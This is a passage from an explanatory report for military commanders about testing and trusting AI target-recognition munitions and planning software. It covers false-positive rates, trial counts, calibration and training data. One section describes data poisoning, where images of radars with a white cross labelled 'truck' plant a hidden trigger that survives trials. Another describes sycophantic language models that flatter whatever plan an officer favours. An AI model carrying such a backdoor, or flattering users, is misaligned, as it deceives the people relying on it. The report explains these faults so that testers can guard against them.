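| 40 | 95% | 92% |
| 400 | 66% | 53% |
| 4,000 | 16% | 10% |

The commander can't change the munition's error rates but may be able to use it when there is less traffic. At the trial rate, the share reaches 90 per cent once traffic falls to about 84 trucks. At the upper bound, traffic has to fall to about 50. If the road empties after midnight, waiting until then could help more than any improvement the engineers are likely to make this month.

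If an order required 95 per cent confidence that the munition's error rate was no more than 1 truck in 200, the munition would be ruled out. Its error rate in testing was exactly 1 in 200, but its true rate could easily be higher. To pass a test with 2,000 trucks, it could make no more than 4 errors.

### How many trials a claim needs

The simplest case is a system that has never failed in testing. Let *p* be its true failure rate per trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

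(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure (2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). For a rate of 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 (2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, rounded up). For small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives a good approximation.

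The larger figure is close to what the brigade needs. For 90 per cent of the flagged vehicles to be radars when 400 trucks are present, the munition may flag only 0.42 trucks on average, a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to show it nearly 3,000 trucks without a mistake, and it has already made 10 mistakes in 2,000. More trials of the same software would probably just confirm that it isn't good enough for this road.

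A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent from 299 to 473. Starting a new series after a failure and reporting only the one without failures is misleading, because a system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing any given series of 299 trials without a failure. Over 14 series, it has a better than even chance of doing so at least once. A certificate recording 299 trials and no failures is therefore very weak evidence if 13 other series went unreported.

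The weakest assumption is usually that the trials are independent. If the 2,000 truck trials were 20 trucks photographed 100 times each, they may amount to something closer to 20 independent trials than 2,000. Twenty trials without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) deals with this problem by treating the chance that a failure follows another failure as a separate unknown, instead of assuming it equals the ordinary failure rate. A commander can get much of the benefit by asking how many different trucks were photographed and on how many different days.

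The trucks used in the test must also be new to the system. The Department's manual calls for an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the development data and that the developers never see. Otherwise the software may score well only because it has memorised those trucks.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some reliability claims would take too long to confirm by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the sort of target engineers set for aircraft controls. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is far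 too few for a good estimate.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement does not show that a program has reached the required reliability. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

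Testing the munition is still useful, because its target of 1 error in 1,000 trucks is modest by these standards. Claims such as "it will not hit an ambulance" are harder to test. If a force expects its munitions to pass over a million ambulances during a war, it would want a failure rate well below one in a million. Showing even a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or nearly six years of testing at one trial a minute, day and night.

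One advantage of a recognition system over an aircraft's controls is that testers can replay stored images to it very quickly. Butler and Finelli accept that testing faster than real time can help with some slow systems, but point out that somebody still has to determine whether each answer was right. An army could also run 3 million images overnight but, as with the 20 trucks, it is unlikely to have pictures of 3 million different ambulances.

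The 95 per cent confidence in the calculation above means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would rarely have done so well. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. To estimate that probability, testers have to combine the results with what they believed beforehand, and with few or no failures the answer depends heavily on those beliefs. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), inventing a complete set of prior beliefs in that situation risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". Conservative Bayesian inference partly solves this problem. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable complete set of beliefs consistent with them.

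Suppose the experts are 90 per cent sure, from the record of earlier versions, that a new munition misclassifies no more than 1 truck in 10,000. The brigade needs to know that the rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. In the worst case consistent with what the experts said, a good munition is only just that good, at 1 in 10,000, and a bad one is only just too bad, a hair above 1 in 1,000, where it is hardest to catch. After *n* trials without an error, the probability that the munition is acceptable is then

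0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

The method that uses experts' prior knowledge reaches 95 per cent confidence after 830 trials, while the ordinary method needs 2,995. If the experts were initially only 80 per cent sure, it needs 1,731 trials. If they were 50 per cent sure, it needs 3,270, which is more than the ordinary method, so weak prior knowledge saves no trials.

The method's weakness is that it reduces the testing needed by relying on prior confidence in the system. Somebody has to justify the 90 per cent, and the people with the most relevant experience often work for the supplier. The method also can't show that the brigade's present munition is reliable enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to systems that have failed occasionally, but 10 errors in 2,000 trucks is strong evidence against an error rate of 1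 in 1,000, whatever anyone believed before the test.

A more promising approach for a brigade is to expand a weapon's use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which early deployments are small enough to contain the risk and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger deployment. The brigade could start with boxes that have hardly any traffic. This only works if someone finds out what each munition hit, which is much harder behind enemy lines than monitoring a car on a public road.

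### Copies of one model

Munitions that run the same model are prone to the same errors, so the brigade can't treat a second munition's output as independent evidence.

This matters most when a supplier offers agreement between machines as a safeguard. Suppose two munitions must both class a vehicle as a radar before either attacks. If their errors were independent, both would misclassify a truck 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or once in 40,000 trucks, and the expected number of trucks hit in the box would fall from 2 to 0.01. If both run the same software on much the same picture, they would both misclassify about one truck in 200, as before. So the safeguard could make the weapon 200 times safer or achieve nothing, and testers can't tell which from the two separate error rates. They have to fly the munitions in pairs and count how often both are wrong about the same truck.

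Even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, but their failures coincided far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers apparently find the same parts of a problem difficult. Two recognition models that different companies trained on similar pictures of similar trucks may well share weaknesses too, though probably fewer than identical copies do.

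A different kind of sensor is a better check. A tarpaulin over a metal frame might look like a radar on camera, but it doesn't emit radar signals, so a munition that also detected emissions would have some protection. But the enemy can switch off a real radar, and a munition that requires both signs would then miss it. The commander would give up some detections to avoid attacking some trucks, which looks like a good trade at 53 per cent.

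### What an update does to the evidence

Test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. With trained software, even repeating the training on the same data can produce a different model, according to the Department's manual. The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit smaller hardware, so the version in the munition may differ from the one tested on a laboratory computer.

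Armies rarely repeat a full set of trials for every update. Suppose testers show the updated munition 200 trucks and it makes no mistakes. Because the sample is smaller, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.5 per cent, higher than the 0.85 per cent for the earlier version, which made 10 errors in 2,000. At 1.5 per cent, it would mistake 6 trucks in the box for targets. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires testers to check that a change has not degraded critical safety features. A munition could pass that check because its self-destruct and recall functions still work, yet have a worse false-positive rate than before.

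Some earlier test results can still apply after a software update. Testers can run the recordings from the earlier trials through both versions and examine every vehicle that the two classify differently. If the results match on all 2,000 trucks, the update probably changed little for trucks like those. If the new version corrects 5 of the old errors and makes 5 new ones, the score is the same, but the software has changed in ways that nobody intended, and the commander should want it tested on new trucks.

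The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Completing 2,995 clean trials in that time would mean running about 100 a day without finding a fault. The target concerns models from commercial vendors, so it is likely to affect planning software at headquarters before munitions. But the test manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so the systems that change fastest have the least settled test procedures.

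### Machines and people

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone video and other imagery. In its first field trial, in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time, and around 80 per cent after just over a week and a handful of updates, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site. In a later comparison by Bloomberg, reported by The Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, or 30 per cent in snow. These figures are for software that engineers have long since replaced, and they leave out how often the soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

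In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of the programme, now lists among its successes models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The think tank SCSP goes further in *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). It calls computer vision mature for spotting changes across wide areas and for following vehicles and launchers over time, and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly.

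Published tests on military vehicles are less reassuring. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga and Nijskens, 2026) compared publicly available detectors on images of military vehicles, some partly hidden. Larger models did better, and extra training on aerial images helped, but all of them still struggled with small objects seen from the air. *YOLOatr* (2025) presents a detector that processes 110 thermal images a second, on a task its developers call prohibitive for human vision. It also outperformed an older detector when the test images differed more from the training images. Both papers compare detectors only with other detectors, so they give limited help to someone deciding whether a munition or an officer watching a screen should identify targets.

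SCSP and the two papers may all be right. Following a known launcher in satellite images is easier than telling a small vehicle from a similar one through a munition's camera, and armies have training images that the public does not. But the brigade needs its munition to do the harder task, so a general statement that the technology is mature shouldn't reassure the commander much.

Much of the evidence in Maven's favour is about speed and popularity, which don't show how often the system is wrong. Breaking Defense (2025), a trade news site, quoted NGA's director as saying that one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes in an exercise. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System, the programme's main display and planning tool (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

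Detecting more objects can even do harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A test would have scored the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle there. Shabibi finds no evidence that early use of Maven reduced civilian harm, but the number of strikes it assisted remains classified, so outsiders can't compare the rates of civilian harm with and without it.

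The strongest published comparison of planning software with human staff comes from DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in September 2025. Seven teams' AI tools and human staff drew up plans for simulated battles. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The people took about 19 minutes and the tools less than one.

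The preceding experiment, DASH 2, had gone less smoothly. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rated the software about as accurate as people, and said one adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

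DASH 3 does not quite show that the weather problem is solved, because people simulated the weather by hand instead of feeding it into the system. The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, and the best of several scores usually overstates performance slightly. Henley does not give the number of plans. If 32 out of 33 were good, the true share of bad plans could be as high as 14 per cent. If 970 out of 1,000 were good, it could be as high as about 4 per cent. Either would still be far better than the staff's 52 per cent. An officer who refuses such a tool because it sometimes errs should have a good reason for preferring the staff.

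But the comparison must also account for the number of plans. In DASH 2, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 10 per cent of 6,000 plans have subtle faults, that is 600 bad plans, and no staff could check them all. A commander needs to know the error rate among the few plans they are shown, which depends on how the software ranks them.

### Questions for the test officer

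The commander can leave this arithmetic to others, and needs only to ask the test officer for the right figures and recognise a poor answer.

| Question | An answer that should worry the commander |
|---|---|
| How many non-targets did it flag, and out of how many? | "It's 99 per cent accurate." |
| With the traffic we expect tonight, how many of its targets will be real, on the average and on the pessimistic figure? | The precision from the test range |
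| How many different trucks did you use, and on how many days? | "Thousands of images" |
| What counted as one trial, and how many looks will it get at each vehicle here? | One image, for a munition that circles for an hour |
| Had the developers seen the test vehicles before? | "They supplied them." |
| Are there any trials that the report leaves out? | "Only the ones before we fixed it," with no record of them |
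| Is the software on my launcher exactly what you tested? | "It's a newer version, so it's better." |
| How often were two munitions wrong about the same truck? | The error rate of one, multiplied by itself |
| How did trained people do on the same vehicles, counting their false alarms? | A figure from a different test |

A commander with time for only one question should ask the test officer how reliable the system will be on tonight's traffic. To work that out, the test officer needs the system's false-positive rate and information from the intelligence staff.

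## What the system's training says about its behaviour

Trials show how often the munition made mistakes under the conditions testers chose, and facts about its training can help predict what will go wrong under other conditions. Engineers built the recognition software by running thousands of labelled images through a procedure that adjusted its internal numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels. Nobody wrote down a rule for what a radar looks like, so the images and labels are the closest thing the munition has to a specification.

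The commander should know where the training images came from, what the labels meant, which mistakes the training penalised most, and what engineers have changed since. The commander doesn't need to see the images themselves.

### Right a quarter of the time

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data.

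The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it doesn't show which change made the system perform worse. But the general problem is common in military work. Armies have many overhead images and few from other angles, and Russian missile launchers are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Some developers fill the gaps with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. The commander should ask what share of the radar images were synthetic, because a simulator may leave out mud, rust and anything else its makers didn't think of.

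### Why unfamiliar inputs cause errors

Training corrects mistakes only on the examples it uses, so a system can learn to rely on any feature that separates those examples. Suppose every radar image came from a gravel test range and nearly every truck image from a paved road. The software could score well by detecting gravel, and would then class a farmer's truck on a gravel track as a radar. Testers who used the same range would never notice the flaw. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, worries in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system might pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer.

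The software often reports high confidence even when it is wrong, because of how it calculates the score. A typical classifier divides 100 per cent among the categories it has. If those are only "radar" and "truck", it has to label a combine harvester as one or the other, and the harvester may score 97 per cent as a radar because it looks even less like a truck. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a company's 2020 video demonstration of an algorithm that supposedly distinguished military from civilian vehicles. In the video, a pedestrian and a tree were marked as identical targets.

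The mix of training images also affects the score. Suppose the software at brigade headquarters was trained on equal numbers of radars and trucks, and gives a vehicle a score of 0.94. This score means the vehicle's appearance is about 16 times as likely for a radar as for a truck (0.94 / 0.06). But the box has 100 trucks for every radar, so the odds that this vehicle is a radar are about 16 to 100, or a probability of 14 per cent. The software is working as designed, and its designers can easily correct for the mix, but only if somebody tells them how many trucks to expect for each radar.

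Newer evidence comes mostly from civilian systems, and some of it resembles Simpson's account. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a camera-based system that predicts safety problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the system's score fell from 0.944 in familiar conditions to 0.774 with blurred images and 0.676 in the dark. Its confidence was almost useless for detecting that conditions had changed, scoring at most 0.543.

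A vehicle classifier did better in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026). On unfamiliar footage, it still scored 0.90 or more for three of the common vehicle types on a measure that combines precision and recall, though its score for minivans fell from 0.91 to 0.72. The classifier could decline to answer, and did so for 25 per cent of the minivans, up from 2.4 per cent. Low confidence can therefore be a useful warning, and the commander should prefer a munition that skips vehicles it cannot classify confidently to one that must always choose.

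Unfamiliar conditions can also make a system miss things. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which a detector was trained on one set of road images and tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. In a second experiment, recalibration made a detector's confidence more accurate in fog, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. If the munition failed to detect the radars in the box, it would circle for an hour without striking, and the staff might conclude that the radars had left and send in the helicopters. They would be less reassured if they knew that no training image showed a radar under camouflage netting.

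The brigade usually can't discover such a decline from the munition's own reports. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), a paper on software that finds targets in radar echoes, explains that a detector's outputs alone generally can't establish its accuracy in new conditions. To measure the munition's accuracy, somebody has to find out what the vehicles really were.

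### What the labels meant

A label records somebody's judgement about an image. If contractors applied the label "radar" to every military vehicle with a raised antenna, the munition would also attack radio vehicles, and its developers would count those strikes as successes. The brigade would receive reports of destroyed radars while the enemy's radar signals continued.

Labels for people are much less reliable, because a photograph or phone record rarely shows whether someone is a fighter. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a tool for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. It used positive-unlabelled learning, in which analysts mark some people in the training data as suspected militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, so nobody has to confirm that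 any particular person is a civilian. The software looks for what the suspects have in common and searches the rest of the population for it.

A 2021 book by the head of the same intelligence unit suggests that sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses might raise a person's score in such a system. People fleeing a bombardment also change phones and addresses repeatedly, so the fighting itself would make civilians look more like the training examples. The list of suspects would grow, and headquarters might mistake this for good intelligence work. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* also lists using a device previously linked to militants as a reported indicator. This could flag a man who bought a second-hand phone.

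Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender. The IDF says its rules require every target to meet the legal definition of a lawful target. That requirement governs what analysts may approve, but it doesn't establish what a training label meant. A commander who receives a person's name from any such system should ask what its training labels meant.

### What the training rewarded

Training reduces a total penalty, and engineers decide how much each kind of mistake adds to it. Suppose they made missing a radar count ten times as much as mistaking a truck for one. In the earlier threshold formula, *H* / (*H* + *B*), *H* is then 1 and *B* is 10. The software therefore does best by answering "radar" whenever the probability of a radar is above 1/11, or about 0.09, whereas the commander's own threshold might be 0.9.

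The engineers may have had a good reason to penalise missed radars more heavily than false alarms. At headquarters, where an officer examines each entry, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed radar may lead to the loss of a helicopter. The same software would be dangerous in a munition, because it would find nearly all the radars but also dive at many trucks that may not be radars. Engineers can offset the penalty by raising the matching threshold, so the commander should ask about the penalty and the threshold together.

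### What changed afterwards

Some systems keep learning from their users. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* warns that such a system may adopt one user's preferences. If an officer tends to approve suspected radars near farm buildings, the software will list more of them, and the officer will approve a larger share of the list. The rising approval rate would look like improvement. The remedy is to compare approvals with what the strikes actually hit. IEMed (2025) lists the lack of such assessments among the concerns about Israel's targeting systems.

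War can make a system's data out of date even if nobody changes the software. Human Rights Watch examined data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, and found population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the military used them. A commander relying on figures like these could mistake a crowded district for a nearly empty one.

### Bias

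SIPRI uses "bias" to mean an unintended tendency to systematically treat certain groups of people unfairly. Bias can make software classify harmless people as threats or fail to detect civilians. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Software that associates groups of armed men with the enemy might flag a hunting party.

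A system may miss civilians in wheelchairs, who may be rare in its training images. A good average score can hide this error, as with the school buses in Trumbull's example, and a commander would see only a low estimate of civilian presence. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so the error would affect more people as the war went on.

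Participants in a SIPRI workshop considered an imaginary munition that attacks people unless it detects that they have raised their arms above their heads. They pointed out that people surrender in different ways in different cultures, and that training data contain few examples of anyone surrendering. They broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully be used to attack people.

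Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, partly because identifying them depends less on judgements about human behaviour. The brigade's radars meet that condition, but local habits still affect what else the munition attacks. If farmers in the valley carry hay on tall metal frames and the trucks in the training data came from another country, the munition's mistaken attacks will mostly hit farmers, mainly at harvest. More local training data would help, but collecting it means watching the local population more closely, which SIPRI's experts saw as a serious harm to privacy.

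### Poisoned data

An enemy can tamper with the training examples, which is called data poisoning, or spoof the trained system in the field. Popular Science mentions a case of spoofing in which researchers made a program classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label on it. To poison the data, an enemy agent might add several hundred images of radars with a white cross on the roof, all labelled "truck". The munition may then learn to ignore any vehicle with a white cross. It would still pass its trials, because none of the 400 radars on the range had a cross.

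The brigade might eventually notice that the munition worked normally except against vehicles with the same odd marking, but by then the paint would already have protected enemy vehicles. The enemy may not even need an agent. If engineers retrain the software on images from recent missions, the enemy could park trucks with dummy antennas where drones will photograph them, and hope that analysts label the trucks as radars.

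Testers can find a hidden trigger only if they happen to try it or have a way to search for it. A record of where each batch of images came from and who labelled it is therefore valuable. If a batch turns out to be suspect, engineers can remove it and retrain the software.

### Training data that nobody in the army has seen

The planning software at headquarters may use a general-purpose language model. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, then train them further, often using people's ratings of their answers. SIPRI notes that many military systems now use models built by private companies, and that commercial secrecy makes the training data hard to examine. Some officials told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data. That condition would probably rule out most of the leading language models.

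Without access to the training text, the staff can't tell which subjects it covered well. A model may have learned a great deal about one country's roads and almost nothing about another's, yet write equally fluent plans for both. The plan for the second country might send tanks over a bridge that can't carry them. Testers also can't be sure that a published exercise was absent from the training text, so they should use new exercises that have never left the headquarters.

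If the people who rate a system's answers during training prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. Boothby lists this tendency, called sycophancy, among the faults that testers must look for. An officer who asks why the northern road is best may get five good reasons from a system that would have given five for the southern road if asked about that instead. The staff can check for this in a few minutes by asking both questions in separate conversations.

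Such a model is safer to use for narrow tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force official Luke Cropsey argues that when uses are restricted, people still have a fairly good intuition about what the results should look like. An experienced logistics officer will notice a fuel estimate that is ten times too high, but hardly anyone could spot such an error in a plan for a whole campaign.

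### How much of this a commander needs

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) describes a common demand that AI should do what people expect, and "for intelligible reasons". Human Rights Watch likewise wants users to be able to see how a system produced an output and from which data. An officer who doesn't know why the software flagged a vehicle has little basis for deciding whether the flag is correct.

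Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair systems, while a soldier needs to know when a weapon will and won't work. He compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to predict them without being able to explain everything they do. He also warns that an explanation may make people trust a system too much.

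The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik offers a practical version of this view in the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024). Programmers, reviewers and commanders would agree on an "Intended Operational Environment", such as thinly populated suburbs in daytime, against regular forces and without extreme weather. A commander who stays within it can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment. The state has to give commanders the description, along with accuracy figures and training. Kwik doesn't think experience can replace the description, since no amount of practice would teach a commander that a reflection from a stained-glass window could disrupt a weapon.

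But the stained-glass window probably wouldn't be in the description either. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because battlefields vary more than any dataset. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) points out that this creates a problem for responsibility, since everybody knows that some failure will come even though nobody may be able to foresee the particular one.

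Unpredictable failures are a good reason to keep a weapon away from civilians, but a weak reason to make commanders study neural networks, since the engineers can't foresee these failures either. Knowing the system's inputs, outputs and limits seems nearly enough, provided that the limits come with reasons. For example, a commander who is told not to use the system at night because all its training images were taken in daylight also has reason to be careful at noon when smoke covers the road.

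### A one-page summary for the munition

The brigade's munition could come with a page like this. All the details are invented.

| Training record | Failure to expect | What the brigade would see |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 images from two desert ranges, May to September, all in daylight | Errors of both kinds in woods, snow, smoke or darkness | Long searches without a strike, or strikes far from any known radar position |
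| Ordinary camera, 500 to 1,500 metres above the ground, looking down at an angle | Misses when the munition flies higher or looks straight down | No strike over a radar that other sensors have located |
| 22 radar vehicles of three models, none under netting; 30 per cent of radar images synthetic | Misses of new models and hidden radars | Radar signals that continue after a search |
| 160 trucks, none with tall frames; no farm machinery | Attacks on hay trucks and harvesters | Burnt-out vehicles near farms |
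| Contractors labelled photographs; "radar" meant any military vehicle with a raised antenna | Attacks on radio vehicles | "Radar destroyed", but as many radar signals as before |
| A missed radar counted five times as much as a mistaken truck; engineers later raised the matching threshold | Some remaining tendency to attack doubtful vehicles | More strikes than there were radars |
| 3,000 images came from an ally, with no record of who handled them | Possible tampering | Repeated misses of vehicles with the same marking |
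| No change to the software since the trials | None from this cause | A different version number on the launcher |

The page should also carry a name and a telephone number, because the brigade will sooner or later meet something that isn't on it.

The first row matters most for this mission, because traffic thins out after midnight. With only 40 trucks in the box, about 95 per cent of the vehicles the munition flagged would be radars if it performed as it did in the trial. But the trial took place in daylight. If darkness made the munition ten times as likely to mistake a truck for a radar, it would flag 2 of the 40 trucks, the same number it would flag among 400 by day. The commander would then gain nothing by waiting for night, because even if the munition still found radars as well as before, only 66 per cent of the vehicles it flagged would be radars, the same share as by day.

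## What the system can perceive, and whether it can tell a test from real use

The munition's situational awareness is much narrower than the term suggests. If darkness makes it much worse at recognising trucks, the commander will want to know whether it can detect darkness. It probably can, because a light sensor costs very little. But it may not be able to detect that a hay truck is unlike anything in its training images, and it cannot detect that a radar crew has surrendered.

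### What the munition has to go on

The munition photographs vehicles with an ordinary camera. It also needs to know where it is, where it may search and whether anyone has called it off. Some of this information is much older than the rest. (The details are invented, like the rest of the case.)

| Input | Age when the munition dives | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | Under a second | Dust, smoke, darkness, netting, decoys |
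| Position from navigation satellites | About a second | Jamming or false signals |
| Orders by radio | As old as the last message that got through | Jamming, hills |
| Boundaries of the box | Hours | Anything that has changed since launch |
| Learned appearance of radars and trucks | Months or years | New models, new camouflage, local farm vehicles |

If a neighbouring unit lets refugees use a road through the search area twenty minutes after launch, the munition will keep searching within the old boundaries unless someone can contact it.

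Old information is a bigger problem for the software at headquarters, which works from other people's pictures. Suppose a satellite photographs a radar at 14:00, the software lists it at 14:40 and the artillery is ready at 14:50. A crew that took ten minutes to pack up and then drove at 30 km/h could be 20 km away by then, outside the box, which is only 14 km from corner to corner. If the screen shows 14:40 beside the entry, the officer may think the sighting is ten minutes old, so the screen should show when the satellite took the picture.

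### What it cannot represent

The recognition software can only label an object "radar" or "truck", however clear the picture is. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. If a radar crew hung a white sheet from the antenna to surrender, the camera would record the sheet, but the software would still label the object "radar", perhaps with a slightly lower score.

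A change of use can be just as hard to see. If the enemy strips the electronics out of a radar vehicle and uses it to carry wounded soldiers to hospital, the vehicle may look much the same from 1,000 metres up. Only someone who knows how the vehicle has been used could tell the difference, and the munition has no record of that.

The camera can't see people indoors. If a radar is parked beside a farmhouse with nine people inside, the munition gets a picture of a radar and a roof. A tester would score the strike as a success, although the expected harm to the people inside might make it unlawful. Better recognition software wouldn't help, because the picture contains no information about who is in the house. A soldier who has watched the house since morning may know, but the munition can't use that knowledge unless the staff redraw the box before launch.

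Decision-support software can combine more sources, and its designers can have it mark a field "unknown", though they don't always do so. If the screen shows "civilians detected: 0", the officer needs to know whether a sensor covered the inside of the house and detected nobody, or whether no sensor could have detected anyone there.

### Jamming and decoys

Jamming can block the satellite signals the munition navigates by, as well as cutting the radio link. The munition then has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1 km an hour, after 30 minutes the munition could be searching 500 metres outside the box, over a village that the staff deliberately left out. Spoofed signals can be worse, because they give the munition a false position that it may accept. Comparing that position with the munition's own estimate should expose a sudden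 jump, but it may miss a gradual shift.

Decoys change the odds of hitting a radar or a truck. Suppose the enemy puts 20 inflatable radars in the box and the munition classes 80 per cent of them as real. At its trial rates it would then flag 16 decoys, 3.8 radars and 2 trucks. The chance that its first strike hits a truck falls from 34 to 9 per cent, but the chance that it hits a radar also falls, from 66 to 17 per cent, so a brigade that wants the radars gone will have to send more munitions. The drivers would be no safer if it kept firing until the radars were gone, because on average it would still hit about one truck for every two radars it destroyed, as it would have without the decoys.

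### When 0.95 means 0.65

To check calibration, the staff need a record of the system's confidence scores and of what each vehicle turned out to be. Suppose headquarters has kept such a record for its list of suspected radars.

| Score the software gave | Entries that were radars, by day | Entries that were radars, at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.95 | 94 of 100 (94%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| About 0.80 | 81 of 100 (81%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
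| About 0.60 | 58 of 100 (58%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

By day the software is well calibrated. At dusk, the average gap between the score and the truth grows from about 1 percentage point to about 27, and an officer who attacks everything scored above 0.9 will be wrong about a third of the time. Vehicles with higher scores are still more likely to be radars at dusk, so the officer can use the scores to choose which entry to check first, but shouldn't use them to skip the check.

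A short record proves little. If the staff had checked ten entries with a score of 0.95 and found that only eight were radars, the shortfall could easily be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly or worse about 9 per cent of the time.

Calibration isn't enough by itself, either. Because 4 of the 404 vehicles in the box are radars, software that gave every vehicle a score of 0.01 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help find the radars.

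### Noticing something unfamiliar

Some departures from the tested conditions are easy to detect without AI. If the engineers trained and tested the munition only in daylight and at altitudes between 500 and 1,500 metres, a light sensor and an altimeter can show when it is outside those limits.

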